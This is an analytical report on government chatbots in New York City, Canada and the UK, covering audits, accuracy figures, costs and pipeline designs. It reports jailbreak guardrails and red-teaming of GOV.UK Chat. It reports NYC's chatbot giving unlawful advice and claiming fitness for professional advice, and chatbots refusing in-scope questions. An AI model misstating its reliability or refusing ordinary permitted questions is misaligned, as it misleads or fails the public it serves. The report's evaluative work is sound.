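Neither Microsoft nor City Hall explained the errors when Reuters asked (Allen, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*). Some of the answers may have come from the model's training instead of the city's pages, because they match federal law. Federal law generally lets private landlords refuse vouchers and businesses refuse cash, while New York is stricter on both. This cannot explain the answer on tips, because federal law also forbids employers from keeping them.

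### "Iron out the kinks"

Weeks before the story appeared, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had told a panel that an error like Air Canada's could not be allowed to happen to government. After the story, Adams conceded that the chatbot was wrong in some areas but kept it online. He argued that any technology has to be put into real use "to iron out the kinks", and his chief adviser compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service.

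The chatbot's page had carried a small note that it might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, the city changed this warning to call the chatbot a beta product and to tell users to check its answers against the links provided and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The first investigation had found that answers often came without links. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

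Adams's argument has some merit, since developers can't foresee every question. But it holds only if users notice and report wrong answers and staff then correct the chatbot.

Staff made corrections. Shibu (2024) tested the chatbot a week after the investigation for *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*. It now answered some of The Markup's questions correctly but still got the cash rule and the minimum wage wrong. It also missed a rule, in force since February, that businesses must post the full price including any credit card surcharge. New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists several rounds of changes to the chatbot's instructions and settings in April, followed by newer OpenAI models in May and June. It lists no chatbot release before April that year.

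At a City Council hearing in September 2024, the chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, described the process behind these changes. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the hearing, had told him that people were still getting inaccurate answers to basic business questions the week before. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), Fraser answered that his office had looked up every time someone had asked one of the questions in the press reports, and had found very few problems beyond the reported ones. He said the office had a team working on improvements and had added controls so that the chatbot would decline questions outside its scope.

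Users contributed much less. They could rate the chatbot from one to five stars, give it a thumbs up or down, and leave comments. More than 19,000 people had queried it by the time of the hearing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024). In all of 2024, the Department of Small Business Services received 16 questions or complaints about the entire business site. A landlord who reads that she may refuse vouchers has no reason to complain, because she does not know the answer is false.

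The people who found the errors already knew the law. They were reporters who had looked it up, housing lawyers and a trade association. The city employed many such people, because its agencies publish and enforce many of these rules. Before the launch, those agencies could have written a few hundred questions with known answers and asked the chatbot each one several times. When auditors later recommended systematic testing of the chatbot, OTI replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary was not detailed enough to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

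### The Comptroller's audit

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2025), requested by the City Council's technology committee, covers the whole MyCity portal. Brad Lander, then the Comptroller (the city's elected financial watchdog), published it on 30 December 2025. By then the chatbot also answered questions about general city services, because OTI had added material from 311, the city's information line, in March 2025.

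The chatbot's main problem had changed from giving false answers to not answering questions. OTI had reviewed 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered, and the chatbot had failed to answer 23, including one about who the current mayor was. It also declined to answer questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, replying that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics. The new controls probably contributed to this, though the audit does not identify the cause.

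In the auditors' tests, the chatbot's answers varied between attempts and with small changes in wording. It refused to answer a question about where a restaurant could put its rubbish, then gave a detailed answer when asked again. A query about a summer camp "for kid 5 year old" produced nothing useful, while "for 5 year old kid" worked. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors noted that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. They tested only a few examples and acknowledged that the results could not be projected to the whole service.

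OTI replied that the chatbot was 95% to 99% accurate, with almost no hallucinations. The auditors found that OTI had calculated this from the questions and responses its system had recorded, rather than from all the questions users had asked. When all questions were counted, the range for August 2025 fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%. OTI's figure also left out responses that its reviewers had marked as having "room for improvement". Even the lower range depends on OTI's own judgement of what was correct. OTI's weekly report for August recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors found them easily.

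The auditors and OTI also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while OTI said that negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses. Both figures are based on roughly the same 50 negative ratings. OTI's calculation assumes that everyone who didn't rate an answer was satisfied. The auditors' figure doesn't measure accuracy either, since annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

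### US$100 million and seven rejected recommendations

By October 2025, OTI had spent more than US$100 million on the MyCity programme, through more than 120 agreements with about 50 suppliers, and wanted about US$81 million more. The figure usually given for the chatbot is roughly US$600,000, about 0.6% of that spending. Shibu attributes the figure to ABC, and it covers only building the chatbot's foundations. The cost of running it is unclear. When a journalist asked at the launch what the city had spent so far, Fraser promised to follow up.

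According to the audit, OTI had planned to build MyCity itself but hired contractors because it had too few staff. It paid one company, Innovative Business Concepts, US$2.5 million under contracts that required a roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates. The auditors asked for these documents for months but never received evidence that the company had delivered them. OTI also could not show them a documented comparison of the costs of building the system and buying an existing product.

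Much of the money went through purchasing methods that attract little scrutiny. Groz (2025), *How Eric Adams's MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark*, calculated that companies had invoiced more than US$73 million through "delivery orders", which the city places under long-term agreements with no spending cap and often does not register with the Comptroller. Groz also found that the chatbot now worked like a search engine, sending users back to the site's pages and links.

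The audit made seven recommendations:

1. Review whether to continue, change or end MyCity.
2. Write a detailed plan with costs and deadlines.
3. Set up a dedicated project management team.
4. Hold suppliers to their contracts.
5. Add basic eligibility checks to the childcare application.
6. Meet the city's own performance standards.
7. Test the chatbot systematically for inaccurate and inconsistent answers.

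OTI disagreed with all seven in a response that the New York City Comptroller printed with the audit. It mainly argued that the auditors had judged MyCity by an old method of project management, in which a team fixes all requirements at the start. OTI said that it worked in short cycles, set priorities as it went, and had separate plans for each part of the portal. It added that Innovative Business Concepts had been hired only for an early, high-level plan, and that the contracts allowed it to drop or replace items. It also pointed to achievements, above all the childcare portal, which had handled more than 150,000 applications and renewals.

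Working in short cycles is a reasonable way to build software, but it does not explain why OTI could not produce documents it had paid for. The auditors found that OTI had formally changed two of the company's contracts to add work but had never asked to remove any. OTI accepted part of the criticism of its staffing, saying a larger in-house team would be beneficial.

OTI said it already carried out adversarial testing of the chatbot and reviewed its responses every week. It accused the auditors of relying on isolated examples and argued that generative AI may answer the same question differently each time. Answers can vary in this way, but that supports the recommendation OTI rejected, which was to ask every test question repeatedly.

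### Closure

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams on 1 January 2026. At a press conference on 28 January about a US$12 billion budget gap, he named the chatbot as a possible saving, called it "functionally unusable" and said that it had cost around half a million dollars. He acknowledged that cutting it would barely affect the gap. His spokesperson said that a member of his transition team had brought him the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY. She confirmed that the city would take the chatbot down, but did not yet have a date.

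Within days, the city had removed the chatbot and replaced it with a notice that the beta test had ended, directing visitors to NYC.gov, according to a 4 February update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It had been public for more than two years without leaving its test phase, and OTI had told the auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of testing.

New York also has a much simpler chatbot, which has attracted far less attention. Since 2020 the Department of Youth and Community Development has offered one that gives preset answers about after-school and family programmes. It averages 2,100 requests a day, according to City & State (2026). The MyCity chatbot took about two months in the summer of 2025 to receive that many questions, though the two services may count use differently.

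## Canada's tax chatbot Charlie and the later AI Answers service

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), which collects taxes and pays many benefits, announced its chatbot Charlie in February 2020 as a guide to filing a tax return. Like the first chatbot at New York's youth department, Charlie at first gave preset answers. In 2025 federal auditors put questions to Charlie, public AI tools and the agency's call-centre staff, and Charlie and the staff did badly. By then another federal team was testing AI Answers, an assistant meant to cover every federal service, and having experts mark its answers.

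### What C$18 million bought

Charlie appeared on 13 of the agency's web pages and replied from scripts. It had no access to anyone's tax file, so it could explain a rule but not tell people whether their refund was on its way. The agency had spent more than C$18 million on Charlie since the 2018–19 financial year, according to figures the government gave Parliament in December 2025 (Nardi, 2025, *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*). About three-quarters of that, C$13.67 million, went to salaries for the agency's own staff, excluding benefits, and C$3.21 million went to IT consultants.

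Over nearly six years, people started more than seven million conversations with Charlie and asked over 18 million questions, at a cost of about C$1 a question. That is cheap compared with a call that takes an agent 16 minutes, provided the answer is right. Many of the questions had little to do with tax law. Between February and April 2025, people asked more than 430,000 questions about the agency's electronic services, and in 2024 the agency classed nearly 180,000 interactions as "chit chat".

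The agency also told Parliament that Charlie's measured "accuracy threshold" was 70% for a period. This could mean the lowest score the agency would accept or, as Nardi read it, a test result. Either way, the agency was prepared to run a tax chatbot that got about three in ten answers wrong.

### The auditors' calls

Canada's Auditor General, Karen Hogan, who audits federal bodies for Parliament, published *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* on 21 October 2025. The report is mainly about telephone service and has two paragraphs on Charlie. The telephone results matter here because they show what service people would have got without a chatbot. The agency received more than 32 million calls in 2024–25. Just over 10 million reached an agent, after an average wait of 31 minutes.

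Between February and May 2025 the auditors phoned the agency 167 times, including 17 calls to the line for the northern territories. They asked at most five questions, all general ones that an agent could answer without opening the caller's file. They marked each response separately for accuracy and completeness. They also listened to a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from real taxpayers, 51 in each of three areas.

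| Area | Auditors' own calls: accurate | Auditors' own calls: complete | Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

The 17% figure that made the headlines covers how staff handled a few specific questions. Real callers with general questions got better answers, partly because some just wanted something simple, such as another office's contact details. Only about a fifth of all answered calls are general, so the percentages for recorded general questions are probably based on about ten calls in each area. The safest conclusion is that staff were good at looking things up in a person's file and much less reliable at explaining tax rules.

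The auditors found a likely reason in how the agency judged its staff. Accuracy and completeness made up a combined 9% of an agent's performance score, while keeping to the schedule and handling calls quickly made up 45%. The agency's own checks were also too generous. In a sample of 51 of its quality evaluations, it had rated every business tax call accurate and complete, but the auditors rated 90% accurate and 50% complete. In one case an evaluator noticed that an agent had misinformed a caller, but nobody corrected the mistake with the caller.

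### Six questions for Charlie

The auditors asked Charlie and public AI tools six tax questions, two from each of three areas. Charlie answered two correctly and the public tools answered five. Six questions can give only a rough impression of accuracy. The published audit also does not include the questions, the marking guide or the names of the tools.

The audit also does not separate false answers from failures to answer. Newspapers reported that Charlie was wrong two-thirds of the time, but some of those failures may have been the "I don't know" typical of scripted chatbots, which does less harm than stating a false rule. The auditors noted only that Charlie's responses were brief and gave little context.

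Anthony Housefather, a Liberal MP, asked Hogan at a committee hearing how the government's specialised tool could be worse than one anyone can use. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*, she said the agency had designed Charlie to hold only general information about personal income tax, so it struggled with business questions. Her explanation is consistent with the score, since four of the six questions were about benefits or business. But the agency had told small businesses in *Did you know that there are digital services* (Canada Revenue Agency, 2024), a notice written in Charlie's voice, that the chatbot could answer questions about "your business and other tax-related matters".

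At the same hearing Hogan told another MP that two out of six was better than callers could expect on general questions. That is true only for questions about individual taxes. At the accuracy rates the auditors measured, staff answering two questions in each area would have got about 2.5 out of six right, slightly more than Charlie. This assumes that the two sets of questions were equally hard, which the auditors did not establish.

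The public tools' five correct answers reflect worse on the agency, because those tools can use only public information, which suggests that the answers were on the open web. Call-centre staff could read the same pages, yet callers were on hold for about 27% of their time with an agent while the agent searched or transferred the call. Better pages alone would probably not have fixed the phone service.

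### The agency's reply

The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings and agreed with all the recommendations, but in the briefing its officials took to the committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), it called 167 calls a small sample. It also cited its own quality programme, which had found 94% accuracy across more than 100,000 calls, most of them about specific accounts, and stated that the Auditor General had confirmed this figure. She had confirmed it only in part, because the auditors' results for account questions were close to 94% for individual taxes and benefits but only 71% for business taxes. The auditors had also found that the programme overlooked inaccurate and incomplete answers.

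None of the audit's recommendations concerned the chatbot. Housefather pointed this out and asked whether the agency should improve Charlie or drop it. Hogan replied that this was for the agency's managers to decide. The agency promised to finish reviewing how it evaluates its staff by September 2026. Global News reported that Melanie Serjak, an assistant commissioner, told MPs the agency was also looking to AI and better training to help agents give accurate answers.

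In CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), some AI experts called it risky for the agency to turn to AI when its human staff were struggling to be accurate. The objection is strong where the agency relies on staff to catch the software's mistakes, but weaker for a chatbot that reads official web pages, because call-centre agents' misunderstandings don't affect its answers.

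### Charlie becomes generative

The agency had already started to replace the scripts. According to The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*, the agency launched a beta chatbot in March 2025 that used generative AI and covered charities, personal income tax and access to online accounts. Hogan described a similar scope to MPs. The audit does not date its six questions or name the version tested, so the auditors may have tested the beta, although the press assumed they had tested the old rule-based Charlie.

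Between April and August 2025 the beta answered more than 1.5 million questions. In November the agency expanded the beta's sources from 6,000 to more than 18,000 of its web pages and said the new version could handle more complex business questions, including tax credits. A reply to the National Post shows that this version draws on retrieved text. When the newspaper asked it why Charlie had cost C$18 million, it said that "the context provided" did not include this information and suggested contacting the agency. The passages its search had found did not cover the question, and the model did not invent a reason.

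The agency told Parliament that pre-release tests had suggested an accuracy of "approximately 90%". It did not say how many questions it used or what counted as correct. If the figure held in live use, a chatbot with the beta's traffic would give about 150,000 wrong answers in five months.

Nobody outside the agency can check Charlie's accuracy, and the agency told Parliament that it could not determine precisely how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but an estimate needs far less work. If experts marked 300 answers picked at random, the result would normally be within three or four percentage points of the true figure. The agency was already reviewing more than 130,000 phone calls a year.

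Later checks by outsiders have been small. *Can you trust the CRA’s AI-powered chatbot?*, a summary of a press test, reports that the tax expert Joseph Devaney held nine conversations with the chatbot and found one plainly wrong answer. The chatbot also struggled with vague prompts, such as one about reporting rules for bare trusts. A columnist asked about royalty income and was impressed with the reply (*The Globe and Mail's I tried out Charlie, the CRA’s AI-powered chatbot. Here’s how it went*, 2026). These results are consistent with 90% accuracy, but also with a much lower rate.

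By October 2026 the Canada Revenue Agency was calling the chatbot a virtual assistant. According to the agency's *CRA's online chat services*, people who sign in to their tax account can now move from the chatbot to a live agent, who receives a summary of the conversation. Agents are available on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., but people still have to phone with questions about business income, capital gains or the tax affairs of someone who has died.

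The page also advises people to write full sentences and to ask "When are individual taxes due?" instead of "When are taxes due?", which leaves it to the taxpayer to be precise. It warns that the information may not be fully accurate and that people use it at their own risk.

The warning leaves people in an uncertain position. The agency can cancel penalties and interest, but not the tax itself, when they result from incorrect information it gave. It decides case by case, and a chatbot's answer would seem to qualify. But the taxpayer would have to show what the answer was, and the agency says in its privacy notice that it does not store chat history. That is hard to reconcile with its reply to Parliament, which refers to transcripts. Anyone relying on an answer would be wise to save a copy.

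### How AI Answers works

The Canadian government publishes most of its information on one large website, Canada.ca, and receives about 3,000 comments a day from people having trouble with it. To address these problems, a small group called the Canada.ca Experience Office built AI Answers with the Canadian Digital Service, the government's in-house digital team. The trials used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts in Canada, but the team can switch to another company's model.

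Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a recorded presentation by the team, and Canada.ca Experience Office's *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026) describe what happens to a question:

1. The software checks the length. It turns away questions of one or two words and questions of more than 260 characters.
2. A first filter looks for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and postal codes, and a second filter uses AI to look for what the first one missed. If they find personal details, the question goes no further and the user has to ask again without them.
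3. The system translates the question into English if necessary and turns it into a short search query.
4. It searches federal websites only, and downloads the relevant pages as they are at that moment.
5. The model receives the pages together with general instructions and special instructions for the department concerned. Ten institutions had their own set during the trials.
6. The model writes an answer of up to four sentences, with one link to the page where the user can check it or take the next step. If it has too little information, it asks a question back.
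7. Further checks look for errors, bias and harmful content before the user sees the answer.

In the demonstration, the presenter typed that he was Alex Smith, had lost his passport and wanted a call back at a number he gave. The system blanked out the name and number and told him that it had not sent the question to the AI. When he asked the minimum age for a driving licence, it directed him to his provincial government, because provinces issue licences. He also asked whether Santa Claus was real, and it replied that it had found no answer on government websites.

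The fourth step downloads pages live, so a changed rule reaches users as soon as someone updates the page, whereas a stored collection like Evrópuvefur's can go out of date. The government tested this on 4 November 2025, when it announced the federal budget. The team wrote special instructions for budget questions within an hour, and says every public question about the announcement received an accurate answer.

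In early testing, the team found that in long conversations the model drifted from the official pages towards what it had learned in training, so users can ask only three questions before they have to start again. After the first trial, the team cut the limit on question length from 400 characters to 260, because longer questions were often confusing or contained attempts to manipulate the system. According to the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025), none of those attempts succeeded, and reviewers found no harmful answers.

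Canada must provide equal service in both official languages, but early French answers contained more errors than English ones, and the model often invented French web addresses by translating English ones. The team now gives the model French search results with an English version of the question, has it draft the answer in English, and translates the draft into French. By the second trial, the scores were almost the same in both languages. The team hopes to drop this workaround when models improve.

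### Three trials

In three trials between June 2025 and January 2026, the team invited visitors on a growing number of Canada.ca pages to try AI Answers. Visitors asked 7,851 questions across the trials, although in the third trial at most 2% of visitors to any type of page tried the service. These results come from the Canada.ca Experience Office.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
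| Dates | 18–26 June and 15–25 July 2025 | 22 October–7 November 2025 | 2 December 2025–9 January 2026 |
| Pages with an invitation | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Answers marked | 13%, or 800 (see below) | 994 | 1,155 |
| Accurate | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Positive feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

Experts from the departments responsible for the subject marked the answers, along with the team's other partners. The questions came from real people, which makes these figures more informative than a test on questions invented by officials. The government was still evaluating its own system, although the departments did not build it and had good reason to object if it misrepresented their rules.

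"Accurate" here seems to mean that the marker found no error, which does not guarantee a good answer. The share of marked answers rated "golden", meaning fully correct and useful, rose from 66% in the first trial to 80.5% in the second. Roughly one in seven answers in the second trial contained no error but fell short of golden. The most common criticism in the third trial was that the link led to a general topic page when the user needed a specific one.

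The office gives inconsistent sample sizes for the first trial. It says experts marked 13% of the answers, which would be about 230, but elsewhere gives the number as 800. The smaller number fits its statement that experts marked 30% of answers overall. With a sample of about 230, the rise in accuracy from 94% to 95% could easily be chance. Software scored 174 of the third trial's 1,155 marked answers by comparing them with similar answers to similar questions. The topics had also changed, to employment insurance, public service pay, Indian status, flu and measles. The evidence therefore better supports a steady accuracy of around 95% than an improvement.

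Positive feedback, however, fell from 88% to 65%. The office described satisfaction as strong and attributed the drop to the third trial's harder topics. That may be right, since a correct answer about employment insurance can be unwelcome or too general to help. But the office did not publish how many people gave a rating, and those who do are rarely typical. In the first trial, 22% of those who gave feedback said they no longer needed to call or visit an office.

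In the first trial, 8.4% of questions were in languages other than English and French, and the answers to them were less accurate. After the team improved translation and search, 94 marked answers in 22 such languages scored about as well as the rest. Follow-up questions remained a weakness in the third trial, when answers to them were 2% more likely to contain an error than answers to first questions, for reasons that were still unclear.

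The team has also used its results to argue against sending the public to commercial tools. Its product manager, Gil Côté, said in the presentation that ChatGPT scored about 56% on a standard set of Canada.ca questions. By contrast, the Auditor General's staff got five correct answers out of six from public tools. The team did not say which version of ChatGPT it used or how it marked the answers, so it is unclear which result better reflects the accuracy of public tools.

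### Errors in the government's own pages

Marking answers also exposed problems with the government's own web pages. When experts traced a wrong or confusing answer to its source, they sometimes found that the model had accurately repeated a bad page. Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs employment insurance, discovered that its site had outdated instructions for submitting forms and was missing information about the Record of Employment, the document that people need from a former employer to claim. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which manages the public service, found gaps in its pages on pay and pensions and instructions that were not in plain language. Several teams began to correct their pages.

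These corrections help everyone who reads the website, including the large majority who never try the chatbot. They also improve AI Answers' next answer without any change to the software, because it downloads fresh copies of the pages.

Outdated official pages also affect how to read accuracy scores. A marker who only compares an answer with the official page will count an outdated instruction copied from that page as correct, but someone who knows the current procedure will catch it.

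### Where AI Answers stands

In March 2026 the team was working towards a pilot on Canada.ca that year, and a test site was open to the public. Government of Canada (2026) guidance for departments gave the 2026–27 financial year, which ends in March 2027, as the expected launch period, and the version online in July gave the same forecast. The service had apparently not launched by early December.

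The guidance asks departments to use AI Answers in most cases instead of building their own chatbots, because research on public trust suggested that the government's AI tools should look and behave alike. It allows exceptions for specific topics, which could include tax, although 22% of the questions in the first trial were about the tax agency's services and AI Answers has its own instructions for them. For now Canada is developing both services. The tax agency's assistant can transfer people to staff, but there are no published figures for its accuracy in live use. AI Answers has not yet opened, though its scores have been published.

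## GOV.UK Chat in the United Kingdom

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about anything on GOV.UK, the government's website, as AI Answers should eventually do for Canada. It opened to the public in spring 2026. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds it, has published far more about its design and testing than New York City or the Canada Revenue Agency did about their chatbots, so the official figures can be compared with the results of outside tests.

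### Three years of trials

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built a first prototype in July 2023 with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and tested it in five phases. Only officials used it in the first three, and colleagues from across government tried to make it misbehave (red-teaming). A dozen outside users then tested it, followed by 1,000 invited users. According to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the answers useful, but the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. In a few cases the system made things up, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. It also failed on long pages, because it passed whole pages to a model that could process only a limited amount of text at once.

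GDS ran two larger pilots before opening the service:

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2024 | 2025 |
| Who could use it | Invited business users | People with a test version of the GOV.UK app for iPhones |
| People | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 in four weeks |

In the website pilot, 30 business pages linked to the chatbot, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time, but GDS had switched to Anthropic's Claude by the app pilot.

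Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) set out plans to release the chatbot in the app, then on the website, and later to add a way to hand people over to a department's staff or complete simple transactions. GDS made the chatbot available to app users on 26 March 2026 without announcing it, so that the team could watch how people used it. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before the official launch on 14 May, with demand strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users at the time.

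In August 2026 GDS still called the service experimental and offered it only through the app. GDS had planned to start testing ways to put it on the website later in the year.

### From 700,000 pages to one answer

According to the system's public record, which DSIT (the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which GDS belongs) published in October 2025, software narrows the website's more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000 before anyone asks a question. It discards types of document that are likely to contain personal data or that do not suit a chatbot. The collection does not include the manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Those manuals explain the tax rules in much more detail than the public guidance.

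The software then splits the pages at their headings into about 700,000 sections, or seven per page. Each section keeps its headings, so a sentence such as "you cannot claim" stays attached to the benefit it is about. An Amazon model turns every section into an embedding. When a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new text to this collection.

A question then goes through these steps:

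1. Software looks for patterns typical of phone numbers, email addresses and bank card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.
2. An LLM judges whether the user is trying to trick the system into misbehaving, which is known as jailbreaking, and returns a pass or a fail. This is the guardrail before writing.
3. An LLM sorts the question by intent. It separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that official guidance can answer, and picks a way to respond. If the wording is ambiguous, the chatbot asks a question back.
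4. As at Evrópuvefur, the search finds the stored sections closest in meaning to the question.
5. A second ranking adjusts the order by type of document and by how current the page is. GDS reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK to set the weights.
6. The model receives the best sections, with their headings and a description of each page, and writes an answer from them with links. If they cover only part of the question, it should give a partial answer and point to the nearest guidance.
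7. Another call to an LLM checks the finished answer against a numbered list of rules. It returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the answer breaks, and the user sees only answers that pass. This is the guardrail after writing.

A writer for Which? encountered these checks when she asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. It first replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On the third attempt, it said that its response had not met the content guidelines and suggested rephrasing the question. She did, and it still gave no answer. The early refusals probably came from the sorting in step 3, and the third from the check in step 7.

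*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a Government Digital Service page for developers, lists examples of what the final check looks for: personal data, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. The full list of rules is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any rule covers an answer that is true but omits an important condition.

### How GDS marks the answers

GDS uses six criteria, and each new version had to improve on at least one without getting worse on the others.

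| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer keeps strictly to the GOV.UK text that the search found |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches a GOV.UK source |
| Factual completeness | No necessary detail is missing |
| Reliability | The chatbot performs and answers consistently |
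| Reputational safety | The chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content |

Most of the testing is automatic. The Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation* describes a program that has the chatbot answer a set of questions and compares its answers with the expected ones. Another LLM judges the written answers. The program can use Amazon's Nova models for this, so that Claude isn't judging its own answers. Two of the measures are factual precision and factual recall. In their usual sense, precision is the share of an answer's facts that are correct, and recall is the share of the ideal answer's facts that the chatbot included. An answer that gives only one of the ideal answer's four facts scores 100% on precision and 25% on recall. GDS has published the program but not the test questions.

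Content designers and specialists from GDS and other departments also check the results by marking samples of real conversations. In the website pilot GDS scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, and in the app pilot it reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence both attacked the system to look for weaknesses. In live use, software flags possible problems for staff to review.

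GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. It counts an answer as accurate only if the answer meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Many of the failed answers addressed only part of the question, so omissions also lower the score. They apparently don't lower the score for Canada's AI Answers, so GOV.UK Chat's 90% is not necessarily worse than AI Answers' roughly 95%.

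The fall in inaccurate answers from about one in four to one in ten is probably a real improvement, because the underlying models and the search both got better in the meantime. However, GDS does not report how many answers each score is based on, how many of those answers were marked by people, or whether the two benchmarks used the same questions. It also publishes no scores by topic. GDS says live performance after the March release matched the app pilot. If so, as many as 1,500 of the first 15,000 questions received an inaccurate or incomplete answer.

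### Blocked attacks and a survey of 45 people

During the two pilots, users made 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot, or just under 2% of all questions if each attempt was a single question. The Government Digital Service says the guardrails blocked all of them, but does not explain how it identified the attempts. If it counted only those its guardrails caught, the total could omit successful attacks.

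Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), written just before the website pilot, acknowledged that testers inside government had already got unsuitable output from the system and that someone might do so again. A year later, the AI Security Institute's tests and a separate security check found the chatbot resilient overall, though with no guarantee that every attack would fail. Such output takes deliberate effort to produce, so people asking about their benefits are very unlikely to see it and much more likely to get an ordinary wrong answer.

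The figures on satisfaction are weaker because they almost certainly come from just 45 people. In March 2026 GDS announced that 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The same post lists one survey for the app study, with 45 responses. GDS does not link the percentages to that survey, but they fit it, since 33 of 45 rounds to 73% and 29 of 45 rounds to 64%.

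With so few responses, the true share who found the chatbot useful could be from about 60% to 85%, even if the respondents were typical of all 641 users. They may not have been, because only 7% of users responded. The results are almost the same as in 2023, when nearly 70% found the prototype useful and just under 65% were satisfied. There is no sign in the survey that users noticed the large gain in accuracy, but the survey is too small to rule this out.

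GDS also did better research on whether the chatbot helps. In the website pilot, it analysed 576 survey responses and ran 99 remote tests in which people each completed five timed tasks. According to DSIT's record, the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, and comparable to using the site's search box. Users liked that it combined several pages and considered it a better starting point for exploring a subject. This result is useful but more modest than the claim that the chatbot saves people time, because many people already use the search box.

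### How a correct page can produce a misleading answer

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns for British taxpayers who cannot afford an adviser, asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions in May 2026. Some answers were good. When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to fill in a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the threshold for savings income as £10,000. It added that other circumstances might still require a return, and explained how HMRC collects the tax without one.

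LITRG also asked the chatbot whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to return the winter fuel payment, which helps pensioners with heating bills. HMRC takes the payment back from people with a total taxable income above £35,000. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot's answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment."

This is right for a pensioner with no other income. But the limit covers all taxable income, so she has room for only another £2,000. If she also earns £200 a month from a part-time job, her total is £35,400 and she must repay. The chatbot then suggested checking whether her income was above the threshold and linked to the right page, so its search had found the correct rule. But its answer began with a definite "no" that depended on a fact the user had not given, and a pensioner with such a job who stopped reading there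 would have been wrong about her tax.

A safer reply would have begun with the condition: "You keep the payment if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less." It could then have asked whether she had any income besides her pension. But her question, like that of the student who did not mention her Migration Notice, does not look ambiguous enough to prompt the chatbot to ask.

The answer about a gifted house was worse, because it left out the condition altogether. LITRG asked whether capital gains tax was due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot said it was not. But the law generally treats a gift of a house as a sale at market value. If a man paid £200,000 for a flat to rent out and gave it to his sister when it was worth £300,000, he would have a taxable gain of £100,000, even though he received nothing. After the £3,000 annual allowance, a higher-rate taxpayer would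 owe 24% of £97,000, or £23,280.

LITRG does not identify the pages behind this answer, but official guidance contains true statements that could lead to it. Capital gains tax is not normally due on a gift to a husband, wife or civil partner, or on a home that the owner has lived in throughout. If the search finds one of these passages but misses the one about market value, the model can write a fluent answer that is based on genuine guidance but wrong for this family.

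Which? found the same kind of omission when it asked about tax on rental income. The chatbot correctly gave the £1,000 allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It did not mention that landlords must choose between the allowance and deducting their actual expenses, or that they cannot simply deduct mortgage interest. It also omitted Making Tax Digital, a new digital reporting system that has applied since April 2026 to landlords and self-employed people with income above £50,000. When the writer asked about Making Tax Digital by name, she got a detailed answer with the right thresholds and dates. The information was in the collection, but a landlord had to know about the new system to ask about it.

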